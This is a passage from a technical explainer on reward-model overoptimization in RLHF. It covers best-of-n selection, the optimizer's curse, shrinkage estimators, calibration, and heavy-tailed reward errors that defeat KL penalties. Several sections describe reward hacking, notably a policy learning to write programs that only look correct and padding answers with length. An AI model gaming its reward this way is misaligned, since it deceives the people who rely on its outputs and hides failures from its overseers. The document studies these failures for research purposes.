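*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) describes a similar reversal in choosing candidates from two groups, one with noisier quality estimates. When there were few places, a rule that ignored the groups selected many more candidates from the noisier group. The rule that maximized expected quality selected fewer candidates from that group than any other rule compared.

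Gui and colleagues prove that unequal noise in unshrunk scores can even make best-of-n worse than a random draw. This happens with large n if the noise follows a bell curve and is largest for the worst responses, because the highest scores then go to bad responses with large errors. In one simulation where quality declined this way, the scores still ranked 83 percent of response pairs correctly. Best-of-n never gets worse as n grows if average true quality never falls as the score rises. Scores calibrated for each prompt meet this condition, so compression alone can't cause overoptimization by best-of-n.

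All this assumes that the system must choose immediately. If it can first run a program, consult an expert or collect another rating, it should also account for how uncertain each score is. Given its score, an unusual response's true quality has a standard deviation of 0.89, compared with 0.32 for a conventional response. The unusual response that scores 0.6 has about a 1 in 270 chance of a true quality above 3, compared with about 1 in 14,000 for the conventional response that scores 1.8.

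Suppose the top two candidates are conventional responses with scores of 2.1 and 1.75, and the best unusual response scores 1.0. The system can measure the true quality of one of the three before choosing. Testing the unusual response improves the final choice by 0.047 points on average, compared with 0.021 for testing either conventional response. The unusual response has an 11 percent chance of being better than the leader, sometimes by a lot, and if it turns out to be worse, the system keeps the leader.

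A system that tests only its highest-scoring candidates gives up this advantage, and the loss can persist. If developers collect new ratings only for responses that score well, they will collect almost none for unusual responses, and the reward model will stay just as uninformative about them.

### How the spread of scores affects learning speed

The speed of learning can depend on the spread of scores even when the ranking is perfect. Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, learn from differences between scores, so there is little to learn from if all likely responses score about the same. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

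(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the reward variance is the variance of proxy scores among the policy's own responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Cutting all scores to a tenth cuts the variance to a hundredth and raises this minimum time about 4.6-fold.

That result holds the learning rate fixed. Without a KL penalty, halving every score halves the gradient, and doubling the learning rate restores it. Uniform compression is therefore a poor explanation for slow learning. Compression that differs between prompts explains it better, because no single learning rate can correct it.

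In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against six proxies. Five were ordinary reward models trained on pairs. The sixth was the gold reward with its scores shrunk a thousandfold on half of the prompts, so it ranked every response correctly but gave almost no signal on those prompts. Gold reward rose much more slowly with this perfectly accurate proxy than with less accurate ones. The training method, RLOO, subtracts an average score but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would have cancelled the shrinkage.

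They also measured how well different properties of the six proxies predicted the increase in gold reward after one epoch, and repeated the experiment in other settings. The table gives the correlations.

| Setting | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
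| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different initial training | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Variance is a strong predictor only in the first setting, and six proxies is a small sample. The evidence better supports the claim that a proxy needs both accuracy and variance. Training on some less accurate proxies even beat training on the gold reward for the first couple of epochs, but with longer training, the gold reward of policies trained on those proxies levelled off sooner and could fall.

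Raising the variance artificially may not solve the problem. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that multiplying all scores by a constant did not change the pattern, and warn that it amplifies noise in the gradient. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes spreading out the scores within each group while preserving their mean and order. This also enlarges the differences between equally good responses. Viswanathan and colleagues object that the source of the variance matters more than its size, because those differences teach the policy only the reward model's quirks.

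The gaps between particular responses matter as well. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. If each output's features are independent of the others', training pushes an output up at a rate of

(its current probability) × (its score − the policy's average score)

A mediocre output that is common at the start can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent one that is rare. In one simulation, the best output scored 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first moved almost entirely to the mediocre output and stalled there. When the researchers lowered the mediocre output's score to −1, the policy went straight to the best one, so this error in the reward sped up learning.

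Flattening the high scores weakens the push towards excellent outputs, even if the ranking stays perfect. Once the policy's average score is close to 0.8, an output with a true score of 1 should have an advantage of about 0.2. If the reward model gives it only 0.82, the advantage is about 0.02 and the push towards it is a tenth as strong.

Shang and colleagues found a similar stall in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to satisfy two constraints at once. One such constraint was starting the response with a verb. When one constraint started out much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally easy, either scheme tended to work.

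Their theory also limits how much unequal compression can matter in a short training run. Outputs that the initial policy almost never produces contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so wrong scores for them have a negligible effect. Even with the right score, the policy would hardly have moved towards a brilliant but very rare kind of response. Best-of-n with a large n does reach such responses, and whether it selects one depends on the wrong score.

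## Why does the highest-scoring response usually disappoint?

The response with the highest score is usually worse than its score suggests. A response can reach the top of a large pool by being good or by getting a score that is too high, and most winners do some of both. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one they estimate highest. They showed that the chosen option is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the option's true value over many repetitions of the analysis.

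### The size of the optimizer's curse

Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who chooses that option should expect it to fall short by 0.85. With more options, the highest estimate has a larger error on average. The table uses Smith and Winkler's figures for up to ten options. For larger pools, it uses a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, which approximates the average maximum of n standard bell-curve draws as (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

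| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment (in standard deviations of the error) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 4.3 |

The growth is slow. Going from 10 options to 100 adds about one standard deviation, and so does going from 1,000 to 60,000.

The curse does not depend on bell curves or on independent errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the winner w and the truly best option b. Then

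score(w) − value(w) ≥ score(w) − value(b) ≥ score(b) − value(b)

Suppose w is the highest-scoring response and b is the one with the highest true value. Since w scores at least as high as b and is worth no more, w's error (its score minus its true value) is at least as large as b's. The estimate for b is unbiased, so b's error averages zero. The estimate for w is therefore too high on average, or at best exactly right.

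Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option then often scores highest even without a favourable error. Smith and Winkler simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with errors of standard deviation 1. A mistake in the simulation made the optimizer's curse look much milder than it is. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures, but the old ones still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

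| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Figure first printed | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

At a separation of 1.0, the choice is correct nearly three-quarters of the time, but the expected disappointment is still more than half a standard deviation.

Errors shared by all responses to a prompt cause less disappointment than errors that differ between them. Suppose two responses are equally good, and each score is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75 percent of the time, and the winner is then overrated. If both scores always have the same error, the winner is overrated only half the time, and the errors cancel on average. A reward model that scores every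 response to one prompt too high and every response to another too low by the same amount therefore causes no disappointment on average.

### How much of a high score is error

Real responses differ in quality, so part of a high score is deserved. Let Q be the gold reward of a response and Z an independent error, so that the proxy score is S = Q + Z. If Q and Z both follow bell curves, the average of Q at a given score lies on a straight line with slope Cov(Q, S)/Var(S). Since Z is independent of Q, the covariance is just Var(Q), and the variance of the score is Var(Q) + Var(Z). Hence

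E[Q | S = s] = E[Q] + (s − E[Q] − E[Z]) · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. Each extra point of proxy score brings only a fraction of a point of gold reward, equal to gold reward's share of the variance in proxy scores. They also prove that the formula holds approximately when the error is small and bounded, whatever the shape of its distribution.

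Suppose a response's score is the sum of its quality and an error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If best-of-n draws 1,000 responses, the highest score is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or 4.58. On average, half of that score is error, so the winner's expected quality is only 2.29.

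Halving every score removes the disappointment. The same response still wins, but its score is now 2.29, which matches its true value. Gelman (2026) writes in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, and that the decisions need not be bad.

If the scores had no error, best-of-n would find a response worth 3.24. The errors lower that value by 0.95 points, and halving the scores does not recover the loss. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, separates this loss, called regret, from the bias in the winner's estimate, and shows that the best correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker cares about.

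Under this formula, expected gold reward always rises with the proxy score, so harder optimization always improves responses, though by less than their proxy scores increase. This kind of error therefore cannot explain why gold reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and they concluded that another kind of error must be involved.

### Estimating the shrinkage from the scores

A developer needs to know the variances of quality and error to tell that halving is right. If the error variance is known, the developer can subtract it from the variance of the scores to get the variance of quality, because the scores' variance is the sum of the two. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. It is Bayesian because it combines each score with a prior, the distribution of true values expected before seeing the score, and empirical because it estimates that prior from the data.

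The best-known example is the estimator that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. Take k scores, each with an error variance of 1, and a guess at their common centre. Let D be the sum of the squared distances of the scores from that guess. The estimate for each option is

guess + (1 − (k − 2)/D) · (score − guess)

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) explains why this works. If the true values follow a bell curve around the guess with variance τ², the right multiplier is τ²/(τ² + 1), as in the regressional formula, or equivalently 1 − 1/(τ² + 1). Nobody knows τ², but (k − 2)/D equals 1/(τ² + 1) on average. James and Stein proved the stronger result that, with three or more options, their estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are.

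Efron and Morris took the batting averages of 18 baseball players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and used them to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. The eight players with the best starts all did worse afterwards, and the eight with the worst starts, who had been hitting .222 or less, all improved. The estimator moved each player's prediction about four fifths of the way from his early average towards the group average. This cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, measured on a scale that makes the noise similar for every player.

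Roberto Clemente had the best start, hitting .400 early on and .346 later. Shrinkage put him at .290, slightly further from the truth than the raw .400. He had an exceptional record from earlier years, but the prior was built only from 18 players' early results and did not include it. Efron and Morris also tested a version that limits how far any one estimate can move, which put Clemente at .351 but gave up some of the overall gain. The same problem arises when a reward model scores a truly outstanding response but has no feature that distinguishes it from the others.

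The true values need not follow a bell curve. A formula that Efron (2011) examines in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* gives the average true value at a score z from the distribution of scores alone. For errors that follow a bell curve with variance 1, *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* writes it as

E[μ | z] = z + d/dz log p(z)

where μ is the true value and p(z) is the density of scores. In the worked example the scores follow a bell curve with variance 2, so the second term is −z/2 and the formula halves the score, as it should. But the formula needs the slope of the density at the winner's score, where there are few scores to estimate it from, so it is hardest to use for the responses an optimizer picks.

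### When the errors differ in size

Shrinkage keeps the ranking if all scores have equally large errors, but it can change the winner if some errors are larger than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with a count. One label is 50 and is nearly exact. The other nine labels can be far off, and five of them are above 50, with the highest at 60. Those nine boxes all hold 45 coins, so the best choice is the box labelled 50.

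Efron and Morris found the same reversal in data on toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The samples differed greatly in size, and the estimator shrank each city's rate by its own factor, Var(Q)/(Var(Q) + Var(Zᵢ)), where Zᵢ is the error for city i.

| | City 1 | City 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate, relative to the expected rate | +29.3% | +21.4% |
| Standard deviation of the error (percentage points) | 30.4 | 3.9 |
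| Estimate after shrinkage | +3.5% | +19.2% |

City 1 had the highest measured rate, but shrinkage moved it down to twelfth place. Picking the city with the highest raw rate would have meant picking one with a small sample. In the earlier example, unshrunk scores similarly favoured unusual responses.

### How a score can be both too low and too high

Squared-error fitting compresses scores, so the best responses get scores that are too low. The optimizer's curse makes the highest-scoring response's score too high. Both can be true because the best responses are mostly not the highest-scoring ones, as we saw with calibrated scores. The table uses the earlier example with 1,000 draws and equal variances of quality and error.

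| Scores | Average score of a response with true quality +3 | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality plus error | 3.00 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| The same, halved | 1.50 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| The same, quartered | 0.75 | 1.15 | 2.29 |

The unhalved scores are right on average for responses of any given quality, but far too high for winners. Halving the scores makes them right for winners but too low for excellent responses. Smith and Winkler distinguish estimates that are unbiased given the true values from those that are unbiased given the estimates themselves. A decision-maker knows only the estimates when choosing. No rescaling makes the scores unbiased in both senses unless the error is zero.

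Quartering the scores compresses them too much, so the highest-scoring response turns out 1.15 points better than its score. Uniform compression therefore reduces disappointment and never causes it.

Squared-error training pushes a model toward the halved scores, because they are the conditional mean. A system that picked the response with the highest single human rating would be using the unhalved scores, which include the rater's errors. An ideal regression-trained reward model would avoid the optimizer's curse, so when the responses a real model scores highest disappoint, its scores must differ from the conditional mean.

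### Why a true posterior mean does not disappoint

A posterior mean is the average true value given the available data. Let D now stand for everything the system knows when it chooses: the prompt, the responses and all their scores. Give each response i the score fᵢ = E[Qᵢ | D], and let the system pick a response w by any rule that uses only D. Once D is fixed, so is w, and therefore

E[Q_w | D] = f_w

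Averaging both sides over all possible D gives E[Q_w − f_w] = 0. The expected disappointment is zero whether the rule picks the highest score, the lowest score or the third response in the list.

The optimizer's curse does not contradict this averaging step, though it seemed to for one reader of Gelman's post. The curse concerns estimates that carry sampling error and have not been conditioned on D. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) gives a similar theorem for online experiments. If true effects and their estimates are drawn in pairs from one population, selecting on the estimates leaves the posterior unchanged. This holds only if the prior describes that whole population. A company that estimated the typical effect of its changes only from experiments that had passed its launch criteria would still have to correct for selection.

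Senn (2008) checked the idea by simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*. Each run had ten options, with a variance of 1 in true value and 4 in error, so the right multiplier for estimating true value from score was 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. In half of the runs Senn took one option at random, and in the other half the one with the highest score. The slope of true value on score was 0.19 for the random options and 0.20 for the winners. Selection changed which scores came up, but the average true value at a given score stayed about the same.

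The match disappears if the ten options share an unknown group average, as similar drugs might. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, calculated the exact error when the variances stay the same but half of the variance in true value is common to the whole group. Multiplying a fairly typical winning score of 3.25 by 0.2 gives a predicted value of 0.65, but a winner with that score is worth only 0.40 on average. The multiplier of 0.2 is an average over differences between groups and differences within them. Differences between groups are easy to measure because independent errors largely cancel in a group's average score. Within a group, true values have a variance of only half a unit, compared with 4 units for the errors, so the right multiplier is 0.11. When the errors are shared more strongly than the true values, the bias reverses and winners are better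 than predicted.

Lu and Deng show that an estimate based on all ten scores has no selection bias, whatever form the true prior takes, as long as the estimate uses that prior. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) reports a view from earlier papers that immunity to selection arises only from assuming independent true values. That view is correct only for an estimate based on the winner's own score alone.

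### When calibration survives best-of-n

A reward model does not see the other drafts when it scores a response, so it can't condition on all the data. For best-of-n it doesn't need to, as long as its scores are calibrated within each prompt. For a fixed prompt x, this means that among the base policy's responses with score s, the average true quality is s:

E[Q | x, s] = s

The system draws n responses to x independently. Because the prompt is fixed, the other responses' scores add no information about response i, so its average quality given all n scores is still sᵢ. The system picks the winner from the scores alone, breaking ties at random, so the winner's average quality also equals its score.

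Calibration is a weaker condition than being a full posterior mean. A reward model can be calibrated even if its score doesn't depend on whether a response's citations are real, and best-of-n does no harm in that case because its choice doesn't depend on the citations either. If the system instead took the longest of its ten highest-scoring drafts, the guarantee would no longer hold, since long responses with a given score might be worse than short ones with the same score.

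The ideal KL-regularized policy also preserves calibration, because it multiplies each response's base probability by exp(s/β), which depends only on the response's score s. The policy produces more high-scoring responses, but the mix of responses at any given score stays the same, so their average quality does too.

A reward model can be calibrated over all prompts together and still overrate the responses that best-of-n selects. Suppose that responses with a score of 3 are worth 3.5 on easy prompts and 2.5 on hard ones, and that the base policy produces equally many of each. Their average worth is 3, so a calibration check over all prompts shows no error. But best-of-n nearly always selects a higher-scoring response on easy prompts, while on hard prompts 3 is about the highest score available. The selected responses with a score of 3 therefore come almost entirely from hard prompts and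 are worth about 2.5 on average.

### What breaks the guarantee in a trained network

A trained network only estimates the conditional mean, so picking the highest-scoring response favours features the network overrates, which is a form of the optimizer's curse. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 equally good kinds of response, each with 25 ratings that have a standard deviation of 1. The average rating of each kind then has a standard error of 0.2, and the kind with the highest average is overrated by about 0.65. Drawing more responses at deployment does not average this error away, because it is in the network's weights and affects every response of that kind.

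A ridge penalty on the weights can correct for this if it is the right size. With a normal prior on a weight, the posterior mean is the ridge estimate whose penalty λ equals the variance of the rating errors divided by the prior variance of the weight. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the correction is no longer guaranteed to work if the assumed prior differs from the real distribution, and that people who are unsure usually assume too wide a prior. In the example with 1,000 draws, someone who took the variance of quality to be 4 when it was really 1 would multiply scores by 0.8. The winner would then score 3.67 but be worth 2.29.

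Overfitting is the optimizer's curse applied to training. Training selects, from the functions the network can represent, the one with the lowest error on the training ratings, and that error is too low for the same reason that a winner's score is too high. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a minimum can't exceed the minimum of the averages. A network that has memorized a lucky rating of 4 returns 4 for that response and scores similar responses somewhat too high. Checking calibration on the training ratings will miss this, so the check needs ratings held out of training.

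The group average is again unknown for a new prompt. The network has to estimate from other prompts how good responses to this one tend to be and how widely they vary, and its scores may be calibrated across prompts but not within this one. Data for checking this are scarce, and two rated responses per prompt, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, are too few to measure calibration for a single prompt. An error shared by all responses to a prompt does not change which one scores highest, but if a developer filters a whole dataset by score, the filter will keep too many examples from prompts whose responses the model overrates.

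Reinforcement learning can also change the mix of responses at a given score, which the ideal tilt would leave unchanged. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A policy can then write longer answers that are no more informative, and the reward model will score them too high even though it scored the base policy's answers accurately.

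The same can happen with a feature that has no effect on the score. Suppose that on a coding prompt, half of the programs that score 3 work and are worth 4, while the other half only look as if they work and are worth 2. The score is then calibrated, because programs that score 3 are worth 3 on average. But an honest attempt at the problem sometimes produces a visibly flawed program that scores 1, whereas a program written to look right always scores 3. Training therefore moves the policy towards writing programs to look right. Once programs that only look right make up nine tenths of those that score 3, the average worth of a program with that score falls to 2.2. The policy's average score has risen, so a developer would need new ratings of the new policy's programs to notice the problem.

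## Why does a low average error not protect against large errors in the tail?

Mean squared error weights each mistake by how often it occurs in the test data, but an optimizer selects for the mistakes that raise a score most, however rare they are. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a reward model scores every response correctly except for one flawed kind, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the base policy's responses. These flawed responses have a true quality of 0 but receive a score of 10.

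The flaw adds 10²/10,000, or 0.01, to the mean squared error. The model makes no other errors, so it explains 99 percent of the variance in quality. A test set of 1,000 responses has a 90 percent chance of containing no flawed response, in which case the measured error is zero.

Best-of-n returns a flawed response whenever the pool contains one, because ordinary responses practically never score 10.

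| Draws (n) | Chance that a flawed response wins | Winner's average true quality | The same with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 | 4.4 |

Training with a KL penalty makes flawed responses common at a smaller distance from the base policy than best-of-n does. At β = 1, the ideal policy gives flawed responses 57 percent of the time, with a KL divergence of 4.8 nats. Best-of-n has the same divergence at about 330 draws but returns a flawed response only 3 percent of the time. They differ because only the penalized policy depends on the size of the score.

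### How far optimization can multiply the error

Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was. To win, a response must appear among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Averaging the squared errors with these new probabilities gives

mean squared error among winners ≤ n × mean squared error under the base policy

With a test error of 0.01 and n = 1,000, the right-hand side is 10, so the bound permits a typical (root-mean-square) error of 3.16 standard deviations. Searching with a perfect reward model would gain 3.24 standard deviations, so an error of 3.16 could cancel almost all of that gain.

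The typical error among winners can come close to the bound. In the example, it is 3.08 at n = 1,000. This happens whenever a flaw is rare enough that the pool seldom contains two flawed responses.

A slightly different bound applies to the average size of the error, ignoring its sign. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, bound the loss from reward errors by

√(1 + χ²) × √(mean squared error)

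where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squares of the probability ratios and so grows quickly when a few responses become much likelier. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. With the same numbers the average error is at most 2.24.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the probability ratio for the ideal KL-regularized policy can reach the order of exp(R/β), where R is the range of the scores. With scores from 0 to 4 and β = 0.25, exp(R/β) is almost nine million, so multiplying the test error by it gives no useful guarantee.

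### How low the test error has to be

To guarantee a typical error of at most 0.5 among the winners of best-of-1,000, the mean squared error on the test set must be below 0.00025, which is hard to confirm. If the ratings contain noise with a variance of 0.3, a test on 10,000 of them measures the mean squared error only to within about 0.004, and the developer must also know the noise variance to subtract it.

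An optimizer with no limit on its search needs a stronger guarantee. If the rarest response has base probability p, the error on any response can't exceed √(MSE/p), where MSE is the mean squared error, since a larger error would by itself push the average above the MSE. The highest-scoring response is then worse than the truly best one by at most 2√(MSE/p), because the model can at worst overrate one and underrate the other by the maximum error. A low enough test error therefore guarantees a good result, but how low it must be depends on p.

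A language model can give a high-reward sequence a tiny probability. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that a reward model scores highly. Their base policy, Llama 2 7B-chat, gives the best one they found a log-probability of about −1,340, or a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². If the reward model overrated that sequence by a million points, its mean squared error over the base policy's outputs would rise by about 10⁻⁵⁷⁰.

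The argument also works in reverse. For any fixed test error above zero, there is a base policy and a flaw rare enough to fit within that error while ruining the result of unlimited search. A KL penalty does not remove the problem when scores are unbounded. Suppose ordinary responses score 0 and a flawed kind with base probability p scores b. The ideal policy gives the flawed kind about half of its output when

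b = β · ln(1/p)

At β = 1, a flaw with a probability of one in a million needs a score of 13.8, which adds 0.0002 to the mean squared error. A flaw with a probability of one in a billion needs a score of 20.7 and adds 0.0000004. Rarer flaws need higher scores, but their contribution to the test error shrinks much faster than the required score grows. A larger β raises the required score in proportion, but a still rarer flaw can reach that score without exceeding the same test error.

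Huang and colleagues prove results of this kind for best-of-n with rewards between 0 and R. They measure the test error ε² for a single prompt, as the mean squared error over the base policy's responses to it. Their bounds concern regret, here the difference in true quality between a good comparison policy and the response actually chosen. They also use a coverage number C, which is low if the base policy often produces the comparison policy's responses. If the comparison policy draws evenly from the best thousandth of the base policy's responses, C is 1,000. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bound on regret is

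R·C/n + √(n·ε²)

As n grows, the first term falls because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response, but the second term rises because the pool is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. The best n is proportional to (R·C/ε)^(2/3), which makes the bound on regret proportional to (R·C·ε²)^(1/3). Cutting the test error to an eighth therefore only halves the bound.

The second term is also provably unavoidable in the worst case. For any ε up to a quarter and any n above a constant, there is a problem on which best-of-n has a regret of order √(n·ε²), up to logarithms. Good responses are not rare in these problems, but best-of-n still fails because the reward model overrates responses that the base policy seldom produces, and a large pool contains them.

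Another selection rule can do better, but only up to a point. Suppose a method can draw responses, read their scores and look up their probabilities under the base policy. Huang and colleagues show that for any such method, and any coverage number of at least 16 that the base policy allows, some problem leaves a regret of at least

¼ · √(C·ε²)

If a reward model's mean squared error is ε² and all of that error falls on one response in every C, the error on each of those responses is √(C·ε²). With C = 1,000 and ε² = 0.01, that is about 3.16 points, or 79% of a scale from 0 to 4. No one can tell from the scores alone whether those responses are excellent or poor.

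These worst-case results show which failures a low test error can't rule out, but not how often real reward models have them. Huang and colleagues note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, which would make their bounds pessimistic. They use the bounds to design a more cautious selection rule based on the chi-squared divergence. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) had already used this divergence for training in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, after showing that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to reward errors.

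### Heavy and light tails

Two reward models with the same mean squared error can behave very differently under optimization if one has more extreme errors. An error X is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Bell curves are light-tailed, while power laws and lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, are heavy-tailed.

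An error drawn from a standard normal distribution has a probability of about 10⁻²³ of exceeding 10. For a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common example of a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability is about 1 in 900, and doubling the threshold to 20 only reduces it to about an eighth.

Suppose quality follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the error is independent of quality with a mean square of 3. The table gives the average true quality of responses that score at or above a given threshold, first when the error follows a bell curve and then when it follows the t-distribution.

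| Minimum score | Average quality, bell-curve error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.15 |

The two reward models are about equally useful at a threshold of 3. With bell-curve error, quality keeps rising as the threshold rises, because a very high score most likely occurs when quality and error are both fairly high. With heavy-tailed error, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from moderately high quality and a moderately large error, so it is almost no evidence of quality.

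Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the threshold for selecting responses by score rises, the average quality of the selected responses can either fall back to the base policy's average or grow without limit. It returns to the base policy's average if the error is independent of quality, has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, and meets a regularity condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. Average quality grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit.

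### Why a KL penalty fails against heavy tails

When scores have heavy tails, a policy can earn a huge average proxy reward by very occasionally giving an extreme response, while its KL divergence from the base policy stays small. For example, if the base policy's scores follow the same t-distribution, a new policy can behave exactly like the base policy most of the time but, with a small probability, draw only from responses that score above a high threshold.

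| Share of extreme responses | Threshold | Average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 15 | 0.020 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |

In the last row, 99.99 percent of responses come from the same distribution as before, so average quality barely changes unless the few extreme responses are extraordinarily good or bad. If the thresholds were a hundred times as high, the proxy reward could be 1,500.

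The divergence shrinks because it is roughly

share × ln(share / base probability of exceeding the threshold)

If a policy moves a small share of its probability to responses whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold, its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about that share times the logarithm of one over the reference policy's probability of exceeding the threshold. As the threshold rises, the share needed to keep the average reward fixed falls in inverse proportion. When the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold, so the KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, and for any chosen reward level and KL limit, some policy exceeds that reward on average while staying below that limit. This also applies to language models because a model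 that chooses one token at a time can produce any desired distribution over complete responses.

When scores are heavy-tailed, the KL-penalized objective has no optimum, because the policy that would be optimal multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β), and the sum of these products is infinite for every value of β. If scores instead follow a standard normal distribution, a policy with a KL divergence of d nats can raise the average score by at most √(2d). Raising the average to 15 therefore requires at least 112 nats, and a divergence of 0.0024 nats can raise it by at most 0.07.

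If the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true quality V, a KL penalty works well. The score is V + X, and the ideal policy's factor splits into two:

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

Since V and X are independent under the base policy, they remain independent after this reweighting, and quality has the same distribution as it would with perfect scores at the same β. The errors use up part of the KL divergence but don't lower quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that when quality has no upper limit, its average under the ideal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The splitting argument also requires exp(X/β) to have a finite average. An exponential tail, though light, satisfies this condition only when β is larger than the tail's scale, so the error must have an even lighter tail for the argument to hold at every β.

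The heavy-tail result shows that bad policies with excellent objective values exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that proxy reward and KL divergence may well grow together, possibly while quality also rises. Gradient methods learn from sampled responses, so a response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ will not influence training unless the policy first becomes more likely to produce it.

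### What the measured tails look like

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues had two reward models score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens each. The models were Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model based on Pythia, both of which did reasonably well on RewardBench. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat.

The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were roughly bell-shaped, as were Starling's scores on the Llama-written text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama-written text because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens. But each Llama-written text began with five random tokens, so it was not an ordinary answer to a user's request.

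Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the experiments also included a direct search for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the base policy. Using it for 1 percent of responses would raise the average proxy reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy. A heavy tail would have allowed a much larger reward gain for the same divergence, though the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

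Later measurements mostly agree. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on when to stop sampling responses, found that a Nemotron reward model's scores for a single prompt were close to a bell curve, with occasional outliers at the low end. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), Skywork-Reward-V2 scored Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's attempts at competition mathematics problems. Across nine further examples, the full set of scores was often skewed or had several peaks, but the top 20 percent fitted the tail of a bell curve.

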